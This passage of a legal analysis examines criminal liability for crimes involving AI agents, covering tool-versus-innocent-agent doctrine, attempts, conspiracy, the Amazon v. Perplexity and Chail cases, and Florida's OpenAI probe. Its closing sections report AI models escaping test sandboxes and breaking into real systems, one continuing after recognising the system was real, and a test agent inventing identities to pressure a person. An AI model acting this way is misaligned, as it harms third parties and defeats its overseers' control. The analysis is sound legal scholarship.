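Coco (2026) takes this view of war crimes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*. Article 25(3)(a) of the International Criminal Court's statute covers crimes that a person commits alone, jointly with another or through another person, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. Some scholars treat the use of AI weapons as commission through another person. Coco objects that an AI system is literally an instrument, not a person used as one. He would therefore treat the human as a direct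 perpetrator, though he accepts that this makes little practical difference because the human is a perpetrator either way.

One of Coco's examples shows why scholars disagree. A cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy's forces deploy the system without knowing this, and it strikes civilians. Coco compares the specialist to someone pulling a trigger, while another scholar he cites sees a crime committed through others. Both descriptions seem fair, because the specialist used a machine and deceived the people who deployed it.

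The same combination could occur in an extortion if an AI agent frightened a mother into paying and then hired a courier through a gig platform to collect the cash. A courier who thought it was an ordinary delivery would be an innocent agent in the traditional sense. The person behind the plan would be guilty whether the software counted as his tool or as another innocent agent.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

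The first federal appeals court ruling on a closely related question came in a civil case about online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store and sued in November 2025 under the CFAA, the federal hacking statute, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A trial judge barred the assistant from the store in March 2026.

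On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant sent pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and received directions in return, but only the user's own browser communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity had not. The judges wrote that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

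The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for shopping with an AI assistant. Because the CFAA has both civil and criminal provisions, they read it as cautiously as they would in a prosecution. But the ruling also creates a risk for users, because if the user is the one who accesses a website, then a user who sends an agent into a system he has no right to enter is the intruder. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose comments accompany McCarthy's article, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's customers. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate them through its terms of service.

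Before the ruling, Kerr (2026) argued in *AI Agents and the CFAA* that when an account holder shares a password, the other person has permission to use the account only while acting as the account holder's agent. That test concerns whether the access was authorised, whereas the Ninth Circuit decided who had carried it out.

The decision gives some support to the tool view, but the court limited it to "access" under the CFAA and to the facts before it. A court might decide differently if the agent ran on a provider's servers and contacted other websites directly. Case 2 is close to that situation, since the provider operates the agent. Even if a court decided that the provider had also acted, the provider would not be guilty of extortion or fraud, because it did not share the man's purpose and stopped the agent when it noticed.

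On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

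### How much criminals already delegate

Two disclosures by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, show how small the human share of a crime can be. In August 2025 the company reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The agent helped choose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes.

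In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same product for espionage against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*. The attackers had told it the work was defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm, much as the mother in *Michael* had told the nurse the poison was medicine.

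The disclosures are the company's own accounts and name no suspects, so they are evidence of how people use agents, not of how courts will treat that use. But having left much of the work to software would be a poor defence. An extortionist who lets an agent suggest the sum still intends to extort money, and a spy who approves only a few major steps still intends the intrusion. According to Help Net Security, Krook examines twenty combinations of actors and scenarios in a paper on AI and gig work and finds direct criminal liability under existing law in only one, where the user deliberately prompts a crime.

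### When the agent changes the plan

If an agent does what its user wanted, the user is guilty whether a court calls the agent a tool or an innocent agent. The classification could matter if the agent departs from the plan. If the agent is a tool, whatever it does is the user's conduct, so the dispute is mainly about his state of mind. If it is an innocent agent, the prosecution must also show that the user caused it to do this particular act, and a large enough departure might break that causal link.

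Suppose the agent finds that the mother is in hospital and calls the grandmother instead. Criminal law has long held that a man who shoots at one person and hits another cannot use his bad aim as a defence. The Utah Code includes the usual rule that, where an offence requires an intentionally caused result, it does not matter that a different person suffered the harm. On the tool view, the man using the agent is in the same position as the shooter. Prosecution is even easier under section 875(b), the federal offence of making threats in order to extort, because he need not have intended to extort money from a particular person.

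A human accomplice who deliberately chose a different victim might be acting on his own account. In a sixteenth-century English case, John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she innocently passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the girl although he had wanted to kill only his wife. Archer, who had advised him and supplied the poison, was not guilty as an accessory because the plan he had joined did not include the girl's death. An AI agent's substitution is more deliberate than a stray bullet, but it still serves the user's goal. The user also chose to let software select the means, so his claim that the crime was no longer his is weak. *Michael* supports the prosecution, since the mother had never asked the boy to do anything.

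The two views differ less when the agent uses a more serious method than the one it was given. Suppose the man tells it to get money with a sad story about a broken-down car, but it threatens to cut off the daughter's fingers. Even if the threat counts as his conduct, he did not intend to threaten anyone, so he is guilty of fraud but probably not of extortion. The answer changes if he told the agent to use whatever worked and expected it to make threats, or if he watched it make them and let it continue.

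An agent might also commit a different crime, such as breaking into the mother's bank account instead of calling her. The man wanted her money, but the CFAA requires an intentional intrusion, and a general wish to get rich dishonestly is not an intention to enter a particular computer without permission. Innocent agency and the tool view attribute conduct to a person, but neither supplies a missing state of mind. Attribution therefore makes the most practical difference for offences with a low mental requirement, where the prosecution may need to prove little more than that the conduct was the user's.

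### When a delegated attempt begins

Because the provider in Case 2 stops the agent before the call, the man's liability for an attempt depends largely on when an attempt begins. It might begin when he gives the instruction, because he has nothing more to do, or only when the agent's work comes close enough to the offence.

The argument for treating the instruction as the attempt is that the person who gave it has finished his part. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, made a similar point in *Commonwealth v. Peaslee* (1901). Peaslee had arranged combustible materials in a building so that a candle could start a fire, and had offered an employee money to light it. The employee refused, and Peaslee later drove towards the building himself but turned back. Holmes wrote that one common kind of attempt is an act that "sets in motion natural forces" that would lead to the crime unless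 something interrupted them. Peaslee's materials still needed a person to light them, which made his conduct harder to call an attempt. He won his appeal because the indictment had not mentioned his request to the employee.

Like a natural force, software can work without another human decision once the man has given his instruction. The *Model Penal Code* directly supports this argument. Its list of conduct that can be a substantial step towards a crime includes "soliciting an innocent agent to engage in conduct constituting an element of the crime". The reason for the rule is that the deceived nurse, unlike a hired killer, does not have to decide to commit murder. A court might say that a machine cannot be an innocent agent, but that reason applies to it just as well.

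The opposing argument is that if the agent's steps count as the man's own, a court should treat him as though he had taken them himself. In England, a man who gathers recordings and writes a script at his own desk is still only preparing, and it would be odd if he became guilty earlier by asking software to do the same work. The agent may also fail to find usable recordings or refuse to continue. The mother is in little danger while those steps remain, and the man can still cancel the task.

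American courts have disagreed over whether hiring someone to kill is attempted murder. In *State v. Davis* (1928), the defendant paid an undercover police officer to kill his lover's husband and gave the officer photographs and a plan. Missouri's highest court held that this was only preparation and reversed his conviction for attempted murder. About sixty years later, in *United States v. Church*, military courts upheld the attempted murder conviction of an airman who had paid an undercover agent to kill his wife. Like Davis, he had done everything required of him. Using an AI agent strengthens the prosecution's argument if the agent is likely to obey, but less so if its safeguards will probably make it refuse.

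German courts take a position between the two arguments. In a 1982 case, a man gave two others a bottle to use in a robbery, telling them it contained a sleeping drug and that they should make the victim drink it. The bottle actually contained hydrochloric acid. The two opened it before the robbery, noticed the smell and gave up. The Federal Court of Justice held that the man had attempted murder, because he had finished influencing them and had let them leave to carry out the plan soon afterwards.

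The same court applied similar reasoning to a trap in 1997. Burglars had eaten and drunk in a Bavarian pharmacist's house and seemed likely to return, so he left out a bottle of poisoned schnapps. None of them came back. The court held that he had not attempted murder. If someone setting a trap is sure that the victim will come, the attempt can begin once he has set it and let events take their course. If he thinks it only possible, the attempt begins when the victim approaches the trap and is in danger. These cases suggest that when an attempt begins depends less on whether an agent is a tool or an intermediary than on how much still has to happen and whether the user has given up control over it.

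That seems the best approach to AI agents as well. If a man approves a finished recording and tells an agent to play it to the mother at nine, he has left almost nothing open, and a court could reasonably treat the instruction as the start of an attempt. But if he types "find a way to get money out of her", the agent has to work out almost the whole plan. If it then spends a week looking for recordings, a court should consider how far the plan has advanced before calling his instruction an attempt.

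Delegation also makes it harder to withdraw. A man who plans to call the mother himself can abandon the crime by doing nothing, but once he has set an agent to work, the crime can continue without him. The Code's defence of renunciation would require him to cancel the task or otherwise prevent the call, and he would get no credit for the provider's stopping it first.

### The answer in Case 2

If the agent had made the call and threatened to hurt the daughter, as the man intended, he would be guilty of the same offences as in Case 1. American prosecutors could rely on § 2(b) or argue that the agent was his tool, and an English court could treat him as the person who made the demand.

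Because the provider stopped the agent, the strongest federal charge is wire fraud, which the man may have completed just by giving the instruction. The agent's interstate transmissions as it gathered the recordings could also complete the crime, if they advanced the scheme. If a court thought the scheme was still too undeveloped, prosecutors could charge attempted wire fraud. The man had chosen his victim, and his agent had collected the recordings and written a script. Together, these acts are strong evidence of a substantial step. By the time the provider intervened, the plan had probably gone far enough to be an attempt, whether the attempt began with the instruction or a little later.

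Extortion is harder to prove. Since no threat reached anyone, prosecutors would have to rely on attempted extortion under the Hobbs Act. They would have to prove an effect on commerce and that he meant the agent to threaten the mother. His instruction mentioned the daughter's voice and the $10,000, but he could claim that he expected the agent to pose as the daughter and ask for a loan. A script full of threats would be weak evidence against him if he had never read it. The rest of his chat history might settle what he intended.

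In England he has probably not attempted blackmail or fraud. The agent still had to make the call, and decisions such as *Geddes*, the case of the man with a knife in a school, suggest that judges would treat everything so far as preparation. A prosecutor could reply that he, unlike Geddes, had nothing left to do. The safer charge is again possessing or controlling articles for use in fraud, under section 6 of the Fraud Act 2006. If the recordings and the script were in an account where he could retrieve or delete them, he probably had control of them even if he had never opened the files.

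## Can a person conspire with an AI system, or an AI system help a person commit a crime?

The man in Case 2 had no human partner. If he had planned the same crime with a friend, prosecutors could have charged both of them with conspiracy, which can be complete before anyone has done much. They could also have charged him with solicitation for asking the friend to take part. Both offences developed to deal with people who draw others into their crimes, so they apply poorly to a plan made with a chatbot.

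### Agreements between people

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, made by people who intend the crime to happen. Many American statutes also require an overt act, which is a step by any conspirator to advance the plan. The step can be as small as buying a phone, which would be far too little for an attempt. The general federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 371, requires an overt act, but federal appeals courts have generally not required one for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In England, section 1 of the Criminal Law Act 1977 requires only the agreement.

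An agreement can be a criminal conspiracy even if the plan depends on something that may never happen. Krook cites *R v Jackson* (1985), in which the defendants agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if a court convicted him of burglary, hoping to get him a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiring to pervert the course of justice, even though the friend might have been acquitted.

The usual reason for punishing people this early is that a group is more dangerous than a lone criminal. Its members can divide the work and encourage each other, and the rest may carry on if one loses his nerve.

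Suppose the man and his friend agree to extort money from the mother and leave all the work to the agent, which the provider stops before the call. In England they have probably not attempted blackmail, but they became guilty of conspiracy when they agreed. Section 1 requires that a party to the agreement would commit the planned offence. A court would probably treat the agent's demand as coming from the men who ordered it, so a defence lawyer could object that the agent was going to make the demand, but the objection should fail.

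Section 371 raises a similar problem because one of the "persons" who conspired must commit the overt act. But one of the men has to instruct the agent, and typing the instruction is an overt act. The friend may also be guilty of more than conspiracy. Under *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), a federal conspirator is guilty of foreseeable crimes that a partner commits to further the plan. If the agent had made the call, the friend could be guilty of wire fraud even if he had never touched the software.

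### Plotting with a chatbot

Under what lawyers call the bilateral rule, federal courts require a conspiracy to include at least two people who really agree. In *Sears v. United States* (1965), the Fifth Circuit reversed the conspiracy conviction of a Georgia sheriff accused of protecting illegal whiskey stills. One of the people he had dealt with was a government informer, and the trial judge had refused to tell jurors that an agreement with the informer alone would not count. The appeals court held that an informer who secretly means to frustrate the plan has not joined it, and so cannot be the second person a conspiracy requires.

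Section 5.03 of the *Model Penal Code* takes a unilateral approach, which requires only that the defendant agreed. A man who agrees with an undercover officer to rob a bank is guilty of conspiracy, because he is as willing to commit the crime as he would be if the officer were sincere. Critics reply that an officer who plans to arrest him adds none of the danger that justifies punishing groups, and that the police could use the rule to create conspiracies.

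Neither rule covers a plan made only with a chatbot. Under the bilateral rule, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the software intended the crime. The unilateral rule removes that difficulty, so it covers an agreement with an undercover officer who is only pretending to agree. But § 5.03 still requires an agreement with another "person", and a chatbot doesn't meet the Code's definition of one. The English statute also requires another person, and since it excludes agreements in which the only other party is a child under ten, it is hard to see why an agreement with a chatbot would count.

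One argument for extending conspiracy law to agreements with AI agents is that an agent can supply skills a lone criminal lacks and won't back out from fear, although its safeguards may make it refuse. But agreeing with a chatbot shows much less commitment than agreeing with a person. Recruiting a human partner means trusting him with a secret that could send both people to prison. A user who types a violent fantasy into a chatbot takes a much smaller risk, and may get an obliging answer whatever he says. If that exchange were a conspiracy, he could be guilty in England without doing anything else. The law of attempt suits his case better because it requires him to go further towards committing the crime.

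He might also believe that he is plotting with a human. If the police used an AI persona to talk to suspects online, a prosecutor in a unilateral state could argue that the suspect had agreed with the officer running it. That argument would be weaker if the officer had left the persona to run unattended. In England, the suspect's mistake would not make him guilty of attempted conspiracy, because the Criminal Attempts Act excludes that offence.

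### Asking for a crime

Under § 5.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person commits solicitation if he "commands, encourages or requests another person" to commit a crime and wants the crime to happen. The offence is complete even if the other person refuses. It is also complete if the message never arrives, provided the sender did something designed to deliver it.

The man in Case 2 requested a crime, but again he did not ask a person, so prosecutors cannot charge him with solicitation. They lose little without that charge if his instruction counts towards an attempt. They can charge solicitation if the agent passes his request on to people. A man who tells his agent to advertise for someone willing to collect a ransom is soliciting whoever reads the advertisement, and he would still be guilty if the website deleted it before anyone read it.

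England replaced its offence of incitement with three offences in the Serious Crime Act 2007. All three require an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, but the crime need not happen.

| Section | What the person must intend or believe |
|---|---|
| 44 | He intends to encourage or assist the crime. |
| 45 | He believes that the crime will happen and that his act will encourage or assist it. |
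| 46 | He believes that at least one of several crimes will happen, without knowing which, and that his act will encourage or assist at least one of them. |

These sections may fit Case 2 better than the American rules do, because they do not expressly require the defendant to encourage another person. Under section 47, a section 44 charge can rest on his intent to encourage an act that would amount to the offence, and his own state of mind can supply any mental element the offence requires. The man asked for a call that would be blackmail, and he meant to profit from it. If no other person is required, he is guilty under section 44 and faces the same 14-year maximum as for blackmail, even though he has probably not attempted blackmail.

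The argument against this reading is that Parliament meant section 44 for people who help with someone else's crime. If the agent is only a tool, the man was preparing his own crime, and section 44 would punish preparation that the law of attempt deliberately excludes. A judge might refuse to let prosecutors avoid that limit merely because the man typed his plan into a machine instead of writing it in a notebook.

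### The chatbot and the crossbow

On Christmas morning in 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, told a police officer in the private grounds of Windsor Castle that he was there to kill the Queen. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Earlier that month he had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and made one called Sarai. When he told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "That's very wise" and told him he would be able to do it, according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. The Journal reported that the prosecutor told the court the chatbot appeared to "bolster" his resolve.

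Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the sovereign, having an offensive weapon and making threats to kill. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) reviews six days of psychiatric evidence. One of Chail's doctors thought his loneliness and depression had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed about much else, but also thought the chatbot's supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions.

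Hilliard accepted that by Christmas Chail had become psychotic and believed he was communicating with an angel through the app. But he found that Chail had conceived the plan earlier in 2021, before he became ill. Chail had bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. The sentencing remarks contain no finding that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, although Krook writes that the judge made one.

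The judge did accept that the chatbot had helped to end the plan. It had also told Chail that his purpose was to live, and he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave up. He received nine years' custody, starting in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence.

If a human friend had typed the same replies, she might well have been an accomplice, because very little encouragement is enough in English law. Krook cites *R v Giannetto* (1997), in which the Court of Appeal accepted that saying "oh goody" to a man who had announced that he would kill his wife could be enough. The prosecution does not have to prove that the encouragement caused the crime, so the friend could not rely on the fact that Chail had already made his plan. The prosecution would have to prove that she intended to encourage him, and nobody had that intention when Sarai replied. Replika's developers presumably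 wanted a companion that supported its users, but that does not mean they intended it to encourage an assassination.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida prosecutors are considering whether a company can be criminally responsible when its chatbot helps someone commit a crime. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured several others. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, had allegedly asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). On April 21, 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

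Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). His theory relies on a state law that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal if someone commits or attempts it. He is considering charges against OpenAI itself (Law360, *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*, 2026). OpenAI called the FSU shooting a tragedy but denied responsibility, and said it had proactively shared information with law enforcement (Fortune, 2026).

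The comparison with a person leaves out intent, the hardest part of the case. Florida's standard jury instruction on principals requires a conscious intent that the crime be done. A human adviser who answered Ikner's questions after learning of his plan might have had that intent, and a jury could infer it from the answers. ChatGPT's answers do not show what anyone at OpenAI intended, or even that anyone there had read the conversation.

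Prosecutors have subpoenaed the company's organisation charts, lists of ChatGPT staff, and policies and training materials on user threats and on reporting crimes to the police. Those records could show who was responsible for dealing with dangerous conversations and what they knew about the risk. Evidence that staff ignored warnings would be damaging, but on its own it would suggest carelessness or recklessness more than a wish to help a gunman.

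The investigation was still under way on September 8 (Rohrer, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*, 2026), and Uthmeier had announced no charges against OpenAI. He also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). Florida is separately suing OpenAI in a civil case that began on June 1, and Uthmeier made another filing in that case in September (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). Ikner's trial will not start until June 2027 (Chaney, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*, 2026).

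### Why developers are rarely accomplices

Any large AI developer knows that some of its customers are criminals. Krook describes tests in which researchers posed as people planning violent attacks and asked ten chatbots about targets and weapons. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. But under American law, a developer that knows its chatbot will help some criminals is not an accomplice unless it also wants the crimes to succeed.

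Just Security illustrates the difference with two prosecutions. Backpage, a classified-advertising website, became the leading American forum for prostitution advertisements. Its staff removed explicit wording from advertisements before publishing them and coached customers on getting past its moderators. Backpage also capped the number of reports it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The chief executive and the sales director pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three other executives, one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, only of money laundering.

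In 2014 prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs. They alleged that it had kept shipping pills for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress, and even after some of the owners were arrested. The government dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop shipping for any particular pharmacy. The dismissal set no precedent, but it shows how hard it is to prove criminal intent against a company that offers everyone the same service.

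The Supreme Court took a similar view in a civil case, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had known for years that the group used their platforms, and that their algorithms had recommended its videos. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in someone else's wrong, and that the companies had mostly just failed to stop the group from using services open to everyone.

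Unlike the platforms in *Taamneh*, a chatbot writes the answer itself. Just Security suggests that the more detailed and targeted the help, the easier it is to infer that whoever gave it intended to assist the crime. A reply about which ammunition fits a particular gun is far more detailed help than anything FedEx did for a pharmacy. But that inference depends on a human helper choosing what to say, and no employee chose the chatbot's words. The staff's own actions would be better evidence of a developer's intent, such as switching off safeguards for customers they knew to be fraudsters or advertising the product to them.

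American law is less clear about suppliers who know about a particular crime. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court said that someone who actively takes part in a crime with full knowledge of it intends it to succeed. The Court left open whether this applies to a gun seller who knows what a customer plans but does not care. An AI company could face that question if an employee read a user's detailed plan for an attack and then deliberately restored the user's access. Usually, the company knows only that some unidentified users will commit crimes, and the case for liability is much weaker.

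English law is stricter as written. An accomplice must intend to assist or encourage, but sections 45 and 46 of the Serious Crime Act require only a belief that a crime will happen and that the defendant's act will help. A company with millions of users could be practically certain that some of them will use its chatbot for fraud. Its main protection is section 50, which gives a defence to someone who acted reasonably given what they knew or believed. A developer with sensible safeguards should be able to rely on this defence, but one that knew its product had become popular with scammers and removed the safeguards to keep their business probably could not.

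### People whom an agent hires

An AI agent can also involve people in a crime who have never met the user. Krook imagines an agent that divides a terrorist attack into small jobs. It hires one person to buy fertiliser, another to buy a backpack, and others to rent storage space, find the location of a major sporting event and buy tickets. Each job is lawful, and a worker who knows nothing about the other jobs is an innocent agent.

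Workers become accomplices if they help with a crime when they know enough about it. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), an English court held that an accomplice must know the essential matters that make up the offence. He does not need to know every detail. In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a man who had guided terrorists to a pub. He did not know whether they would use guns or a bomb, but he was guilty because he had expected an attack of that kind.

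Krook sets out five scenarios and considers who would be liable in each.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on knowledge |
| The user asks for a crime | Liable | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | Not liable | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
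| A group of users instructs the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| A network of agents does the work | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

He also counts the AI agent itself as a fourth party, which brings the total to twenty combinations. He finds that liability is clear in one, possible in ten and absent in nine. Five of those nine concern the AI agent, which he considers impossible to prosecute under current law, so another party may still be guilty of the same crime. A sixth concerns the unidentified user, who may be just as guilty as any other criminal if he asked for the crime. He would still have to be found, and a new offence would not help with that.

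The existing rules can handle one version of the network of agents, the scenario that looks most difficult. Suppose the man in Case 2 tells a lead agent to extort money from the mother. The lead agent assigns the voice clone to a second agent and the call to a third, while a fourth hires a courier through a gig platform to collect the cash. Krook worries that a long chain makes it hard to show what the user intended or foresaw. That is a serious problem when the user set a lawful goal, but this man asked for the extortion, and adding agents between him and the mother does not change his purpose. The companies whose models he used did not have that purpose.

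The courier is an accomplice, and perhaps also a conspirator, if she knows that the mother is paying because of a threat. Conspirators do not have to meet. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of salesmen who helped sell whiskey at illegal prices without knowing who owned it. An agent that carries the man's offer to the courier and returns with her acceptance could connect the two much as a human go-between would. The argument for conspiracy is weaker if the man never expected the agent to hire anyone.

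A courier might only suspect the truth, perhaps because the job is to take an envelope from a crying woman and ask no questions. In the United States, suspicion alone would not normally make the courier an accomplice, although a jury could treat her as knowing the truth if she deliberately avoided finding out. In England she is at greater risk, because suspicion can be enough for a money laundering offence once she handles the cash.

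Krook also suggests that hired workers would usually escape liability if the user abandoned the crime. He relies on a 2006 Law Commission report that described gaps in the old law and led to the Serious Crime Act 2007. Under that Act, a worker who rents a van for someone she believes will use it in a robbery can be guilty even if the robbery never happens.

A worker might also know about a crime when the user does not. Suppose the user gave the agent a lawful task, but a courier realises from the agent's messages that it is extorting the money she has agreed to collect. She cannot be the user's accomplice, because the user has committed no crime. English courts have sometimes convicted a secondary party when the person who did the act was innocent. In *R v Millward* (1994), a farmer was guilty of procuring a fatal driving offence after he sent an employee out with a badly maintained trailer,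 although the jury acquitted the employee. It is unsettled whether that reasoning applies when software did the act, but prosecutors may not need it, because a courier who knowingly takes extorted money can herself be guilty of theft or money laundering.

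## Who is liable when an agent does what nobody asked?

The man in Case 2 wanted the crime his agent was preparing, but nobody at the firm in Case 3 wanted a threat, so a prosecutor cannot show the intent that an attempt requires. Recklessness is enough for some other offences, but most of those apply only if the harm has happened. If an agent begins a crime nobody asked for and fails to complete it, there may be no offence to charge anyone with.

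### The gap between attempt and recklessness

In one version of Case 3, the debtor hears his relative's voice threatening violence and pays what he owes. In the other, the firm's software scans outgoing messages and blocks the threat, so the debtor never learns of it. For each version, the table lists the most likely American offences for a manager in charge of the agent.

| The manager's state of mind | The debtor hears the threat and pays | A filter blocks the message |
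|---|---|---|
| Wanted the agent to threaten the debtor | Extortion and making a threat | Attempted extortion |
| Knew of a substantial risk that it would | Making a threat | Probably none |
| Never thought about it | Probably none | Probably none |

The manager who knew of the risk may be guilty if the message arrives, because recklessness can be enough for a threat. If the filter catches the message, he is probably guilty of nothing, although he behaved the same way.

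Extortion requires an intent to extort, and the payment doesn't show that anyone meant to get money by threats. A manager who later learns how the agent collected the money, and keeps it, might be charged under 18 U.S.C. § 880, which punishes people who knowingly hold the proceeds of extortion. He could argue that nobody had committed extortion.

Legislatures have closed this gap where lives are at stake. Under § 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that may put someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. That could cover an operator who lets an unreliable agent adjust hospital ventilators. It would not cover a blocked message to a debtor, who was never in physical danger. England has no such general offence, but its health and safety law requires employers to protect the public from risks as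 well as from injuries. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees over dangerous bacteria in a cooling system, although prosecutors had not shown that any passer-by inhaled them.

### Models that broke into real systems

In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (June 2025), the lawyers Peterson and Nolette imagined a hospital that tells an AI agent to handle its billing, maximise receipts and obey the law. The agent works out that the hospital is going broke and starts inflating its claims to the government. Peterson and Nolette thought it was only a matter of time before an agent committed a crime. Within about a year, several agents had done things that would have been crimes if a person had done them deliberately, though these involved hacking rather than fraud.

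In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

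OpenAI's disclosure led other developers to check their own records, and more cases came out over the following weeks.

| Developer | When it happened | Systems entered | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic | From April | Three organisations | July 24 | July 30 |
| Meta | Not stated | One company | Not stated | August 6 |
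| Google | May | Three companies | Late July | September 18 |
| OpenAI | June | An Australian health statistics service | August | Late September |
| OpenAI | June | A fire-history service in New South Wales | Not stated | October 2 |

Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models entered real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target and wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

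Google's incidents resembled Anthropic's, and the same outside firm, Irregular, ran the tests. One cause was that the fictional target shared its name with a real company (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). In the Australian intrusions, the models were looking up answers to questions about Australia, rather than taking a hacking test, when they went past what the websites allowed (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*). Those intrusions are closer to Case 3, where the agent also has an ordinary task.

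The closest parallel to Case 3 comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In August 2026 it announced that an agent had invented online identities during a test and used them to pressure a real person into approving malicious code. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, adds that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Nobody had authorised the agent's behaviour. The public account describes impersonation and pressure on a stranger but does not mention threats.

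### "Knowingly" and "intentionally"

The CFAA is the obvious statute for these incidents. Its broadest offence applies to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. Other CFAA offences require the defendant to act "knowingly" and with a further intent, such as an intent to defraud. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised.

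In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models used government websites in ways they were not authorised to, and apologises. This more or less concedes that the access was unauthorised, so the dispute is about intent.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, the result would read like an indictment with a confession attached. The agents left a lot of incriminating text. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed the risk against the goal. But Ohm's substitution also adds what prosecutors lack, which is a person whose mind a court can examine and who has a legal relationship to the company. Whether an AI system can have criminal intent is a separate question.

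Leonard Bailey, who used to run the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the CFAA as it is now worded. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, doubted that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intention to a company that had not wanted the intrusion. He called it "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies were trying to hack anyone (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

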